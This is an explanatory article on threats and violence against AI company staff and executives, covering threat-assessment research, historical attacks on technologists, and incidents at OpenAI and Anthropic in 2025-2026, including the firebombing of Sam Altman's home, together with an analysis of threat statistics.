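# Physical security of AI researchers and executives against violence and coercion

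## Who is at risk, and from whom?

Physical security for AI researchers and executives means protecting the people who build and run AI companies from violence, threats and coercion. Coercion here means forcing someone to act or to disclose something by harming, detaining or threatening them or people close to them. Police forces and private firms have guarded politicians, judges, film stars and business leaders for decades, and much of what researchers know about attackers comes from those cases. AI companies started later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had round-the-clock security since 2024 and told prospective shareholders in its 2026 stock-market filing that it had "experienced threats to employee safety", according to Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*.

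### Who is exposed

Chief executives and founders are the people most likely to have a guard. This service, known as executive protection, covers named people at work, at home and in transit, usually at the employer's expense. In 2025, Anthropic's board decided that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, needed more protection, as did their families. An attack on a home endangers everyone in it, and someone who cannot reach a guarded executive may be able to reach a relative.

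A researcher with a famous paper or a large online following is almost as easy to identify as a chief executive, but may have no guard.

Ordinary employees are at risk because they work for a company that somebody hates. Often they experience only a lockdown, in which they must stay inside a building with controlled entry while security staff check a possible threat. But threats can also extend to their families. In April 2026, according to Lin, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false identity allegedly threatened online to harm employees' children as punishment for the company's supposed theft of his work. Police classified this as a terroristic threat but made no arrest.

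Guards and receptionists get less attention than any of these people, but they meet an intruder first. That same month, a man entered the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco office by tailgating (following closely behind someone with a badge) and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". According to records seen by The Wall Street Journal, he also said he needed to warn someone. It is hard to tell whether he was making a threat or a confused attempt to prevent one, but the guard had to deal with him either way. The Associated Press article *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that San Francisco's district attorney charged a man over the April 2026 firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and alleged that he had tried to kill both Altman and a security guard there.

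### Four sources of danger

Some people act on beliefs about AI, such as that it will kill everyone, take their work or ruin the natural world. They want to stop it, punish those responsible or draw attention to their cause. They would usually prefer a famous target but will often settle for another. U.S. Secret Service research found that attackers of public figures consider several targets before they act. The accused man in the Altman case, who has pleaded not guilty, allegedly carried a list of AI executives and allegedly told guards at OpenAI's headquarters that he had come to "kill anyone inside". People outside AI companies can be targets too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports that the Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment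 against local officials over AI policy or data centres.

Threats that arise from a personal grievance or fixation are different, at least in theory, because the person wants redress, revenge or a relationship and may have no opinion about AI. In June 2026 an Anthropic customer demanding a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. Someone like him would presumably target any employee who could give him his money, or any employee at all, while someone fixated on one individual will target only that person.

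The best-known evidence comes from a study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent person in the United States between 1949 and 1996. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) summarises it for police. Sixty-seven of the 83 acted alone. Their ages ranged from 16 to 73, almost half had attended college or graduate school, and few had ever been arrested for a violent crime. No demographic profile fits them. About two-thirds were socially isolated, almost all had a history of grievances and resentments, and many had told someone they were interested in attacking a public figure. Because the study covered only attacks on prominent people, it provides very little evidence about the danger to AI company engineers who are not publicly known.

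The terms "threat assessment" and "protective intelligence" come from this work. Threat assessment means judging from a person's behaviour whether they are moving towards violence, regardless of what they have said. Protective intelligence means collecting information about people and events that might endanger those being protected. Fein and Vossekuil use both terms for a single process, but it helps to distinguish collecting information from assessing the threat, since a company can be good at one and bad at the other.

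Belief and grievance are also hard to separate in actual cases. The job applicant who allegedly threatened children had an entirely personal complaint about an AI company. Prosecutors describe the defendant in the Altman case as an opponent of AI with a written programme, while his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate. The four sources are best read as motives, and one person can have more than one.

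Criminals after money want a ransom or an asset they can move quickly. They need no grievance against their target, only someone who can pay or a relative of such a person. The crime of this kind closest to the technology world is the wrench attack, in which criminals use violence or threats to make someone hand over a digital secret, such as a cryptocurrency key. A rich early employee would suit them as well as a founder, and might be easier to reach. This is still mostly an argument from incentives. None of the threats against Anthropic that Lin describes is a ransom crime, although the case of the customer with the pistol comes close.

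A state might target AI researchers to gain knowledge or to disrupt a rival's work, and governments have targeted scientists in other fields for both reasons. Its choice of victim would depend on its aim. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run it. A state that wanted to steal them could coerce anyone with sufficient access, unless the company uses multi-party authorisation, which requires several people to approve a sensitive action. Tacit knowledge, the know-how that written documents do not fully convey, is harder to take because the state would need a particular expert to be alive and to share it. A state that wanted to disrupt a laboratory would look for the person whose loss would most set back its work.

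There is little evidence of anyone pursuing AI staff in this way. Anthropic's filing mentions "attempts to obtain confidential information through physical or digital means" but does not attribute them to anyone. In the closest court case, prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge has set his trial for 20 January 2027. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" when they asked the court to detain him. Citing those ties in a detention request does not amount to alleging that he worked for a government, and hiding a recorder, if he did, would be eavesdropping rather than coercion.

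### Protest, law-breaking, threats and violence

Most people who object to AI companies do nothing illegal. A case from San Francisco shows one boundary between legal and illegal protest. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a group that uses non-violent protest to demand a permanent international ban on AI development, chained and locked the front door of an OpenAI office and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business*, police told them that they were on private property and could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused.

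The protesters at the chained door were breaking the law, though without violence, and the same protest on the sidewalk would have been lawful. A jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, 68, on four misdemeanour counts after Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for the defence. The judge then threw out the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", her lawyer told Gazetteer SF (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). Her sentence was 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, with an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. One of the counts was refusing to disperse at a "riot", which could mislead anyone who reads only the charge sheet, since neither account mentions an injury.

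Threats are a separate offence, and California has recently widened it. In October 2025 the governor signed a law to cover threats against workplaces, schools, hospitals and places of worship even where the speaker names no particular victim, as the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bill to prosecute threats against schools, workplaces* (2025) explains. That closed a gap that mattered to ordinary staff, whom a threat to "the office" endangers without naming. The text, which Public.Law's *Penal Code section 422.3* reproduces, still sets a high bar:

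- The speaker must wilfully threaten a crime that will cause death or great bodily injury, and must intend the words as a threat, though not necessarily intend to carry it out.
- The threat must be so "unequivocal, unconditional, immediate, and specific" that it conveys a serious purpose and an immediate prospect of action.
- Somebody must reasonably be in sustained fear as a result.

Much alarming speech falls short of this. In August 2026 a Claude user allegedly typed into a chat that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the police and banned his account, and he later told a newspaper that he had been joking. It is not clear that a joke typed to a chatbot, even a nasty one, shows an intent to threaten anyone, but a security team would understandably act before a court decided.

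The last category, violence, is the use of force against people, and for protection purposes it includes attempts that hurt nobody. Research gives little support for treating the four categories as a ladder, with protesters at the bottom and killers at the top. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995), in *Threat Assessment*, point out that some people who pose a threat never make one, and the U.S. Secret Service found that attackers rarely threaten their target beforehand. Courts have to judge what a person said or did, whereas threat assessors judge what the person is likely to do next. Assessors may therefore be much less concerned about a loud protester than about a silent man who has begun preparing an attack.

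### Attacks on technologists before modern AI

Violence against people associated with technology predates chatbots. Between 1978 and 1995 Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics teacher whom the FBI called the Unabomber, killed three people and injured nearly two dozen with home-made bombs in a campaign against modern technology. His first bomb hurt a security guard at Northwestern University, according to Time (2013). According to Smithsonian Magazine, his later victims included the president of United Airlines, a university secretary and a computer shop owner, the first person he killed.

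On 24 June 1993 a mail bomb seriously injured David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. HISTORY.com's *Unabomber mail bomb injures Yale professor* (2009) recounts that a similar bomb had injured a geneticist in California two days before. Gelernter lost the use of his right hand, and the blast damaged his right eye. The bomber, Ted Kaczynski, later sent him a taunting letter, quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Unabomber Taunts Victim From 1993 Mail Bombing*, which said that many people resented the way "techno-nerds like you are changing the world". C-SPAN's *Drawing Life*, a page on Gelernter's memoir of the attack, describes him as well known for his scepticism about computers. His opinions seem to have given him no protection, and Kaczynski apparently targeted him simply for being a professor of computer science.

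In 2011, a Mexican group inspired by Kaczynski, Individuals Tending Towards Savagery, attacked researchers. It regarded nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, as the worst product of a civilisation it wanted to bring down. On 8 August, a parcel bomb exploded at the Monterrey Institute of Technology, on a campus in the State of Mexico (Americas Quarterly, *Rogue Group Attacks Nanotechnology in Mexico*). The group had addressed the parcel to Armando Herrera Corral, a computer scientist who ran the institute's technology-transfer centre. He escaped with burns and a burst eardrum. His colleague Alejandro Aceves López, a robotics researcher sitting beside the parcel, took the force of the blast in the chest, and metal pierced his lung (Phillips 2012, *Armed resistance*).

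The group said it chose Herrera for his job. It named five more researchers at the institute and six other universities as presumptive targets, and it had already told professors and students to be afraid. People near the chosen targets were also at risk. An earlier bomb, meant for the head of engineering at another university, had wounded a security guard, and Physics Today's *Unabomber copycat bomb injures Mexican scientists* (2011) quotes the group as declaring that "wounding or killing teachers and students does not matter to us". The group also sent an incendiary device to the offices of Greenpeace Mexico, which it considered too soft.

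In related attacks in Europe, anarchists tried to bomb an IBM nanotechnology laboratory near Zurich in 2010, and a gunman shot a nuclear engineering executive in the leg in Genoa in May 2012. Physics Today's *Scientists under attack by eco-anarchist groups* (2012) connects the Genoa shooting to the Informal Anarchist Federation. If the attackers wanted to frighten people out of the field, they failed in Mexico, where one scientist told Phillips that enrolment in the country's nanotechnology programmes had risen from 500 to 800 in a year. But a biotechnologist whose laboratory arsonists had set on fire told him that she was "terrified of these people".

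### What is new

Most of Kaczynski's victims were unknown to the public. The leaders of AI companies are famous, so a stranger with a belief or a fixation can focus it on someone whose face he sees every week. Executives have been targets before, including the president of United Airlines, whom Kaczynski injured with a bomb in 1980. But few industries have had so much public feeling directed at so few people.

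Altman and other AI industry leaders are also unusual in having said that their own technology could bring mass unemployment or mass destruction. Dario Amodei has warned that it could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Fortune (2026) partly blames statements like this for the backlash against AI. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's current head of alignment science replied that the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade is more than 10%, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. Nanotechnology is a partial precedent. Its best-known doomsday scenario, in which self-replicating robots spread out of control, also came from an engineer in the field, but he described it in a book about the future and was not running a company that said it was building such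 robots.

People disagree about whether such statements make violence more likely. After the attack on Altman's home, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "doomers" to look at what they had "helped incite", and others answered that AI executives had been saying much the same things. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was wrong to blame AI safety researchers, but that people can misread arguments about stakes this high as a justification for extreme action. That seems right, and it applies to a chief executive's warning as much as to a protester's. The belief that a few named people may be about to end the world is dangerous in someone who is already unwell or angry. It might also be true, so asking everyone to stop saying it is a poor solution.

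The last change is that AI experts have become clustered, which matters more for criminals and states than for believers. Leading AI companies compete for a small pool of experts, many of whom work in a handful of organisations, offices and neighbourhoods. Kaczynski could have attacked any of hundreds of computer scientists instead of Gelernter and made the same point, but a government that wanted to learn how a leading laboratory trains its models would have far fewer people to choose from.

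## What threats and attacks have AI companies faced since 2025?

Most of the public record of threats and attacks against AI companies since 2025 concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has had the two most serious incidents, a lockdown in November 2025 and the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Anthropic has had a longer series of threats, none of which seems to have led to violence.

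### The lockdown at OpenAI, November 2025

The lockdown followed a quarrel inside Stop AI, whose members had chained the door of an OpenAI office nine months earlier. According to Fortune (2026), co-founder Sam Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, in a dispute during which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, quotes a statement in which the group said the victim had refused to give Kirchner access to funds. The group added that Kirchner's behaviour and remarks about non-violence had made the victim fear that he "might procure a weapon" and use it on employees of companies pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

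Stop AI expelled Kirchner, one of its founders, and warned the police and the AI companies it campaigned against that he might be dangerous to the companies' staff. Earlier that month, the group had claimed responsibility when someone walked on stage during a public interview with Altman and served him with a subpoena to appear as a witness in a criminal case.

Shortly before 4 a.m. on 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Later that day, San Francisco police received an emergency call about a man allegedly threatening to harm people at OpenAI, and the company told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside. According to Wired's reporting on the internal alert, summarised in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, OpenAI told staff that an activist had expressed interest in "causing physical harm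 to OpenAI employees", and he may also have tried to acquire weapons.

OpenAI also told employees to remove their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. These precautions make sense if the danger is to employees in general, because an attacker with no particular person in mind may be able to identify a target only by a badge or logo. A senior member of the security team said on Slack, the company's internal chat system, that there was no indication of an active threat at that time.

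Wired did not name the activist, but Stop AI did the next day. Wilkins cautioned that it was not yet clear whether Kirchner had made the threats.

Nobody has shown publicly that Kirchner planned an attack. The case against him consists of a frightened colleague's account, an emergency call and a company's internal alert, which may not be independent. Stop AI had taken its fears to the police and to the companies, so OpenAI could have heard one person's worry by more than one route and taken the repetition as corroboration. The worry may also have been right, since the people who had worked with Kirchner were best placed to notice a change in him.

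He was still missing nearly five months later, when Fortune revisited the group on 15 April 2026. No established news outlet appears to have reported since then that he has been found, and there is no public sign of criminal charges. The allegations remain untested because nobody has been able to put them to him. Wynd Kaufmyn, the protester later convicted over the chained door, told The Atlantic that he had "the weight of the world on his shoulders".

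OpenAI was still probably right to lock down. It had a man's name, a claim about weapons and a warning from his fellow activists, and the lockdown meant an unpleasant day for its staff. Stop AI's members lost the most. Fortune reported that the group's momentum "unraveled" after Kirchner vanished. Another prominent member, Guido Reichstadter, was jailed in early December for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Stop AI has since said that it removed both men in 2025.

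### The firebombing of Altman's home, April 2026

Before dawn on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, set an exterior gate alight and ran away. Less than an hour later, according to authorities cited by Fortune (2026), a 20-year-old from Texas named Daniel Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and allegedly threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested him there. SFist (2026) reports that neither incident injured anyone and that the device struck only the gate.

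The authorities say that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to kill Altman. Court records unsealed three days after the attack allege that a surveillance camera recorded him outside the house, according to ABC7 News' *TX man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026). The FBI searched a Texas home connected to him on the day the records were unsealed. The Next Web's *He carried a kill list of AI CEOs* (2026) reports that he had a jug of kerosene.

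ABC7 San Francisco reports that the "kill list" in that headline is a list of AI executives he was allegedly carrying, which prosecutors say also gave addresses. This may be the most important allegation in the case for everyone in the industry except Altman. If it is true, he had found out where to reach executives whom he had apparently never threatened and who had probably never heard of him. The list alone does not establish that he would have attacked any of them.

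#### How much warning was there?

PauseAI, a campaign group, told the Associated Press that Moreno-Gama had no role in it but had joined its forum on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier. He posted roughly 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though someone had flagged one as "ambiguous". Discord banned him for "off-platform behavior" after his arrest.

The ambiguous message was harder to recognize as a warning at the time than it is in hindsight. The 34 messages were spread over two years, about one every three weeks, and a large forum about the possible end of the world must contain plenty of ambiguous remarks from people who never hurt anybody. PauseAI's moderators had only some text from a stranger in another state, whereas Kirchner's colleagues had seen him at close range and had reason to fear him.

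Altman first responded by publishing a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it "might dissuade the next person". He suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker that week might have contributed, and also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. Within days, people were again arguing about whether warnings of catastrophe inspire violence.

#### The charges

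Moreno-Gama faces state and federal prosecutions. The eight state charges include attempted arson, possession of an incendiary device and two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The Next Web puts the maximum sentence at life in prison. SFist lists the federal charges as attempted property damage, destruction with an explosive and possession of an unregistered gun. None of the accounts of that morning mentions a gun. The weapon in this charge is probably the Molotov cocktail, because federal law counts an incendiary bomb as a "firearm" that its owner must register.

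The main dispute in the state case is over the defendant's intent. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life," according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that public defender Diamond Ward answered that the case was "a property crime at best" and that prosecutors had overcharged it.

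Attempted murder in California requires an intent to kill, which the fire at the gate does not prove. A man who wanted to frighten Altman or get into the news might have thrown the same bottle at the same gate. The prosecution has better evidence of intent in the journey from Texas, the writings, the list and the alleged threats at the headquarters afterwards. The count concerning Altman's security guard looks harder to prove because a plan to kill Altman does not necessarily include killing his guard, though anyone who sets fire to a guarded house at night can expect a guard to be there.

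Ward also said that Moreno-Gama had been in "an acute mental health crisis", which bears on the question of intent. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution so that the defendant can have treatment, and may later dismiss the charges. His lawyer said that the defence was not pursuing diversion for now and that Moreno-Gama was receiving treatment.

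Craig Missakian, the U.S. attorney whose office brought the federal case, raised the possibility of terrorism at a press conference on 13 April. California Insider's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder for Molotov Attack* quotes him as saying that his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an aim "to change public policy or to coerce government or other officials". A political belief may not be enough to meet that condition, since someone who attacks a chief executive because he thinks the company is about to kill everyone may want to stop the company but not to influence officials.

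#### Where the case stands

Moreno-Gama first appeared in state court on 14 April, and Judge Kenneth Wine postponed his arraignment for three weeks at his lawyers' request. At the arraignment on 5 May, he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, as Newsday (2026) reports. Wine ordered him held until trial. In the federal case, according to Courthouse News, his lawyer did not ask for his release because the state was already holding him, but reserved the right to ask later.

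At the July hearing, the court also set a date for the state's preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. There is no firm public account of any later stage. No verdict or plea deal has been reported in either case, and the allegations remain unproven.

#### Gunfire a few days later

Within days of the firebombing, somebody fired a gun near Altman's home, and police made arrests. Moreno-Gama cannot have fired it, because he was already in custody. It is unclear whether the shots had anything to do with Altman or what became of the people arrested. People fire guns in large American cities for many reasons, so without evidence about motive it would be a mistake to count this as an attack on an AI executive, even so soon after the firebombing.

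### Threats against Anthropic, April to November 2026

A man tailgated into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April, five days after the firebombing. According to records The Wall Street Journal saw, he was carrying an envelope with the name of an executive he said was in danger, and a guard had to rush to stop him. The encounter ended without violence.

News of the attack on Altman may help explain the timing. It could have led an unstable person to believe that another executive was next, and it would certainly have made guards quicker to stop a stranger and record the incident. Both effects would increase the number of recorded incidents in the weeks after a well-publicised attack, but only the first would mean that the danger had grown.

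The rejected applicant allegedly threatened employees' children the same month, and the customer with the pistol sent the message in June. Lin describes both threats. The one against the children is more alarming because they had nothing to do with the company's decisions. Neither threat is known to have led to charges, and there is no public sign that the customer ever turned up.

Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". The newspaper found that the company already knew of several people involved in incidents reported to police, according to Boguslaw in The American Prospect. That is mildly reassuring, but it is impossible to judge how well the process works without knowing how many other people Anthropic was watching.

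#### The user who had Amodei "in his sights"

In August 2026, a Claude user wrote messages about a rifle and Dario Amodei that he later called a joke. The story comes from The San Francisco Standard, a local news site that obtained the police report and published its article on 4 September 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts the Standard's timeline, in which the man wrote the messages on a Friday afternoon in August and Anthropic notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Brinsa also places the messages six weeks before another Claude user's threat in Florida, which was in the news by early October 2026. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* says Anthropic called the police "last year", which would mean 2025, but this is almost certainly a slip.

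(Brinsa's article has a dating problem of its own. It places the man in the lobby a few days after these messages, whereas the records seen by The Wall Street Journal date him to 15 April.)

Anthropic told the police that the man intended to kill its employees. A spokesperson told the Standard that the company's response was "our safeguards process working as intended". By 4 September police had not arrested the man and prosecutors had not charged him.

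The episode went less smoothly than the spokesperson's remark suggests. Nearly four days, including a weekend, passed between the messages and the call to the police. A man who really had bought a rifle and meant to use it would have had time to do so. The company's reviewers may have seen the messages late, or seen them promptly and taken a while to decide that they were serious.

Anthropic also refused to show officers the messages themselves, citing internal policy, Boguslaw reports. The police therefore had only the company's summary of the threat. California's law on threats depends heavily on exact words, and it is difficult to see how a detective could decide whether "in his sights" met its standard without reading the surrounding sentences. A threat assessor would want to read them too, because the same phrase can appear in a joke or a plan.

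In Florida, a 30-year-old woman allegedly told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic reported her, and deputies arrested her at home on a felony charge. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. The alleged threat was not against an AI company, but the case shows that messages to a chatbot can lead to a serious charge. At least three such conversations had reached the police since August, according to a Tom's Hardware headline linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). Whether companies should report chats at all is contested.

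#### A threat from South Korea

In the most recent case, on 24 November 2026, a man in his forties in South Korea who was annoyed by one of Claude's answers typed that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. According to *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026), Anthropic passed the message and the man's user information to the FBI, which asked South Korea's national police for help. The police traced him through his internet address and went to his home on 2 December with a special operations unit standing by. They found no explosives.

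He explained that he had been angry and was swearing at the chatbot as a joke. The police decided that he posed no danger and closed the matter on the spot. *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times), confirms that they had not opened a formal case. Euronews' Greek headline, *Η αστυνομία έκανε έφοδο στο σπίτι Νοτιοκορεάτη για απειλές στην Anthropic* (2026), calls the visit a raid, which may have given readers a more dramatic impression.

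Anthropic handed over the man's words this time, which it had declined to do in San Francisco three months earlier. The company may have changed its policy, may treat the FBI differently from a city police force, or may have thought a threat to send a bomb called for fuller disclosure. The police who went to the door had what they needed to judge the threat, but if the man had been serious, they would have arrived eight days too late.

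### What the cases share and where they differ

None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone at an AI company. The only alleged victim of a completed assault was Hall, who wanted to shut the companies down. Each identified suspect seems to have acted alone, as did most attackers in Fein and Vossekuil's study. No published account connects any suspect with a ransom demand or a foreign government.

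The motives in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases look different, probably because different kinds of record have become public. Kirchner and Moreno-Gama, the men in the two OpenAI cases, both opposed AI on principle. The people who threatened Anthropic include a rejected applicant, a customer who wanted a refund and a user who disliked an answer, all grievances that airlines and banks also face. Journalists have seen police records about Anthropic, including reports of threats that led to nothing, while the two OpenAI cases were too dramatic to stay private. OpenAI has so many customers that some of them have surely threatened it too.

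The same caution applies to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which have no case as well documented as these. Companies have little reason to publicize threats against their staff, and doing so may encourage imitators. A company's absence from the table below is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has threatened its staff.

In the only case with clear violence against an AI executive's home, the public record contains no earlier threat to the target, Altman, only one ambiguous forum post. The people who announced their intentions, to a chatbot or a customer service department, are not known to have done anything further. This is the most troubling difference between the cases for anyone trying to prevent an attack, and it fits the U.S. Secret Service's finding that attackers rarely threaten their targets first. But one attack is far too few to establish a pattern, and some of the threats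 may have come to nothing because people usually responded to them, by locking a building or calling the police.

Only the April attack is known to have led to criminal charges. In the other cases, a suspect disappeared, a man in a lobby may have been trying to help, and police in South Korea decided that an angry customer was not a threat. A company would underestimate the danger if it counted only prosecutions and overestimate it if it counted every alarming message.

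| Date | Target | Source of danger | Prior warning | Harm done | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | OpenAI staff | Alleged belief-driven threat by Sam Kirchner | Stop AI warned police and companies | None to staff; alleged assault on Hall beforehand | Kirchner still missing in April 2026; no known charges |
| 10 April 2026 | Altman, his guard and OpenAI's headquarters | Opposition to AI, say prosecutors; acute psychosis, says the defence | One "ambiguous" forum post | Fire at a gate; no injuries | State and federal charges; not-guilty plea in state court; no reported verdict |
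| Days later, April 2026 | Unclear; shots near Altman's home | Unclear | None known | None known | Arrests; outcome unclear |
| 15 April 2026 | A top Anthropic executive | Unclear; possibly a confused attempt to warn | None known before he entered the lobby | None | No known charges |
| April 2026 | Children of Anthropic employees | Grievance of a rejected applicant | The alleged online threat | None known | No arrest |
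| June 2026 | Anthropic's office | Grievance over a refund | The customer's message | None known | No known charges |
| August 2026 | Dario Amodei and Anthropic staff | Claude user who said he was joking | Messages to Claude | None known | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
| 24 November 2026 | Anthropic's headquarters | User in South Korea, angry at an answer | Message to Claude | None | Police closed the matter at the scene |

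## How likely is an attack, and is the danger rising?

Any one person at an AI company is very unlikely to be attacked in a given year. It is harder to tell whether the risk is rising, because there are too few attacks to show a trend, and threats, though easy to count, are a poor guide to attacks.

### The sevenfold rise

The best-known figure comes from Liferaft, a firm that sells threat monitoring, which reported that digital threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold from late February to May 2026. Lin recounts that its chief executive, Jonathan Graff, told The Wall Street Journal he was surprised by "how bad it's gotten over such a short period of time". Liferaft does not seem to have published its raw counts or its definition of a threat, so the rise could have been from ten threats to 70 or from 10,000 to 70,000.

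The figure also combines threats against people with threats against buildings. Suppose Liferaft found 100 threats in February, ten against executives and 90 against data centres, and a total of 700 in May. If neither kind fell, the May total could include anywhere from ten to 610 threats against executives. An executive deciding whether to hire a guard would want to know the actual number.

Data centres probably account for much of the rise. The Soufan Center, a non-profit that studies extremism, tracked posts about them from July 2025 to July 2026, mainly on X and Reddit. Its *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) reports hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of all the hostile ones. Most direct threats of violence were against infrastructure, and many of the vaguer posts used words like "fire" or "kill" about targets as broad as "everyone involved". The Center searched for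 posts about data centres, not AI in general, so it would have missed many threats against AI executives. But its results show how easily threats against buildings could dominate a count that also includes threats against people.

The starting month matters because, in the Center's own data, a surge in posts began in April 2026. A count that starts just before a surge and stops soon after it will look dramatic. The hostility also began before late February, since The Soufan Center (2025) had already described threats to sabotage data centres the previous November. Threats came in bursts and then died away, so we cannot tell from a count ending in May whether the higher level lasted. The number of threats will also rise when far more people post about data centres, even if the same small share of posts is threatening.

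Liferaft benefits when executives feel threatened, so readers have good reason to want to see its method, but this is weak evidence that the rise was imaginary. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) also found a rise that spring in direct threats against people seen as driving AI forward. Threats probably did rise, but the number seven deserves little weight.

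### Police records, company statements and incident counts

Journalists have published police records, mostly about Anthropic in 2026, but these cannot show a trend because no comparable figures exist for 2024 or 2025. Lin points out that the company's stock-market filing does not date the threats against its employees. However, the company's round-the-clock security suggests that it was worried well before Liferaft's count began.

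In a survey reported by Reuters, 42% of security chiefs across several industries said they had seen a significant increase in threats of violence against executives over two years. Among those at US technology companies, the figure was 66%, according to The Next Web's *Why rising threats against tech executives may signal a deeper crisis* (2026). These figures reflect impressions, and security chiefs have some interest in believing that threats are increasing. But that is true in every industry, so it does not explain why the figure is higher at technology companies.

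The longest count of actual incidents comes from the Security Executive Council, a research and advisory firm for corporate security departments. Working with Mercyhurst University, it found 424 incidents worldwide in which someone targeted a senior executive between 2003 and October 2025. Ninety-five of them took place in the first ten months of 2025, twice the 2024 level. Security Management's headline, *Executive Targeting Incidents Doubled in 2025, Report Finds*, is accurate, but the count includes protests, so many more demonstrations outside executives' homes could double it without any increase in violence. Activism was the main motive in 66% of the non-violent cases, while the violent ones came mostly from crime (52%) and personal grievances (28%).

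About 130 of the 424 incidents were violent, or roughly six a year worldwide. Technology companies accounted for 17% of all incidents. If the same share of incidents was violent in every industry, there was about one violent incident a year against a technology executive worldwide. The real number must be higher, because the researchers relied on news reports and public records. The Council's managing director, Bob Hayes, acknowledged the limits of such sources in SecurityInfoWatch's *Executive Targeting Reaches Record Levels as Threats Expand Beyond CEOs* (2026). Old incidents are also harder to find than recent ones, which would make the count rise over time even if incidents had not become more frequent.

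Personal motives were behind only 65 of the incidents, but nearly 80% of those involved an armed assailant. For AI companies, a person with a personal grievance, such as anger over a refund, may therefore deserve more attention than a crowd of protesters.

### Congress and the health insurers

The record of threats against members of the US Congress is much longer. The Capitol Police, who protect them, opened 3,939 threat assessment cases in 2017, according to their *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2024* (2025). They opened 9,474 in 2024 and 14,938 in 2025, a rise of 58% in one year, to about 28 cases for every voting member.

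The case count in U.S. Capitol Police's *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026) covers "concerning statements, behaviors, and communications" directed at members, their families, their staff and the Capitol complex, so not every case is a threat. The force has expanded a 24-hour centre that receives reports, and one of its senior officers said that outreach to congressional offices had increased reporting. Better record-keeping therefore accounts for some of the rise, but probably not all of it.

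The Capitol Police series also shows how little a few months of data can establish. Cases fell by 22% between 2021 and 2022 and then doubled over the next three years. Extrapolating from either period would have produced a badly wrong forecast. Assaults have also been far fewer than the thousands of cases recorded each year. Axios' *Threats against members of Congress skyrocketed in 2025* (2026) treated two assaults within a week in January 2026 as remarkable: a man sprayed Representative Ilhan Omar with a liquid from a syringe, and someone punched Representative Maxwell Frost.

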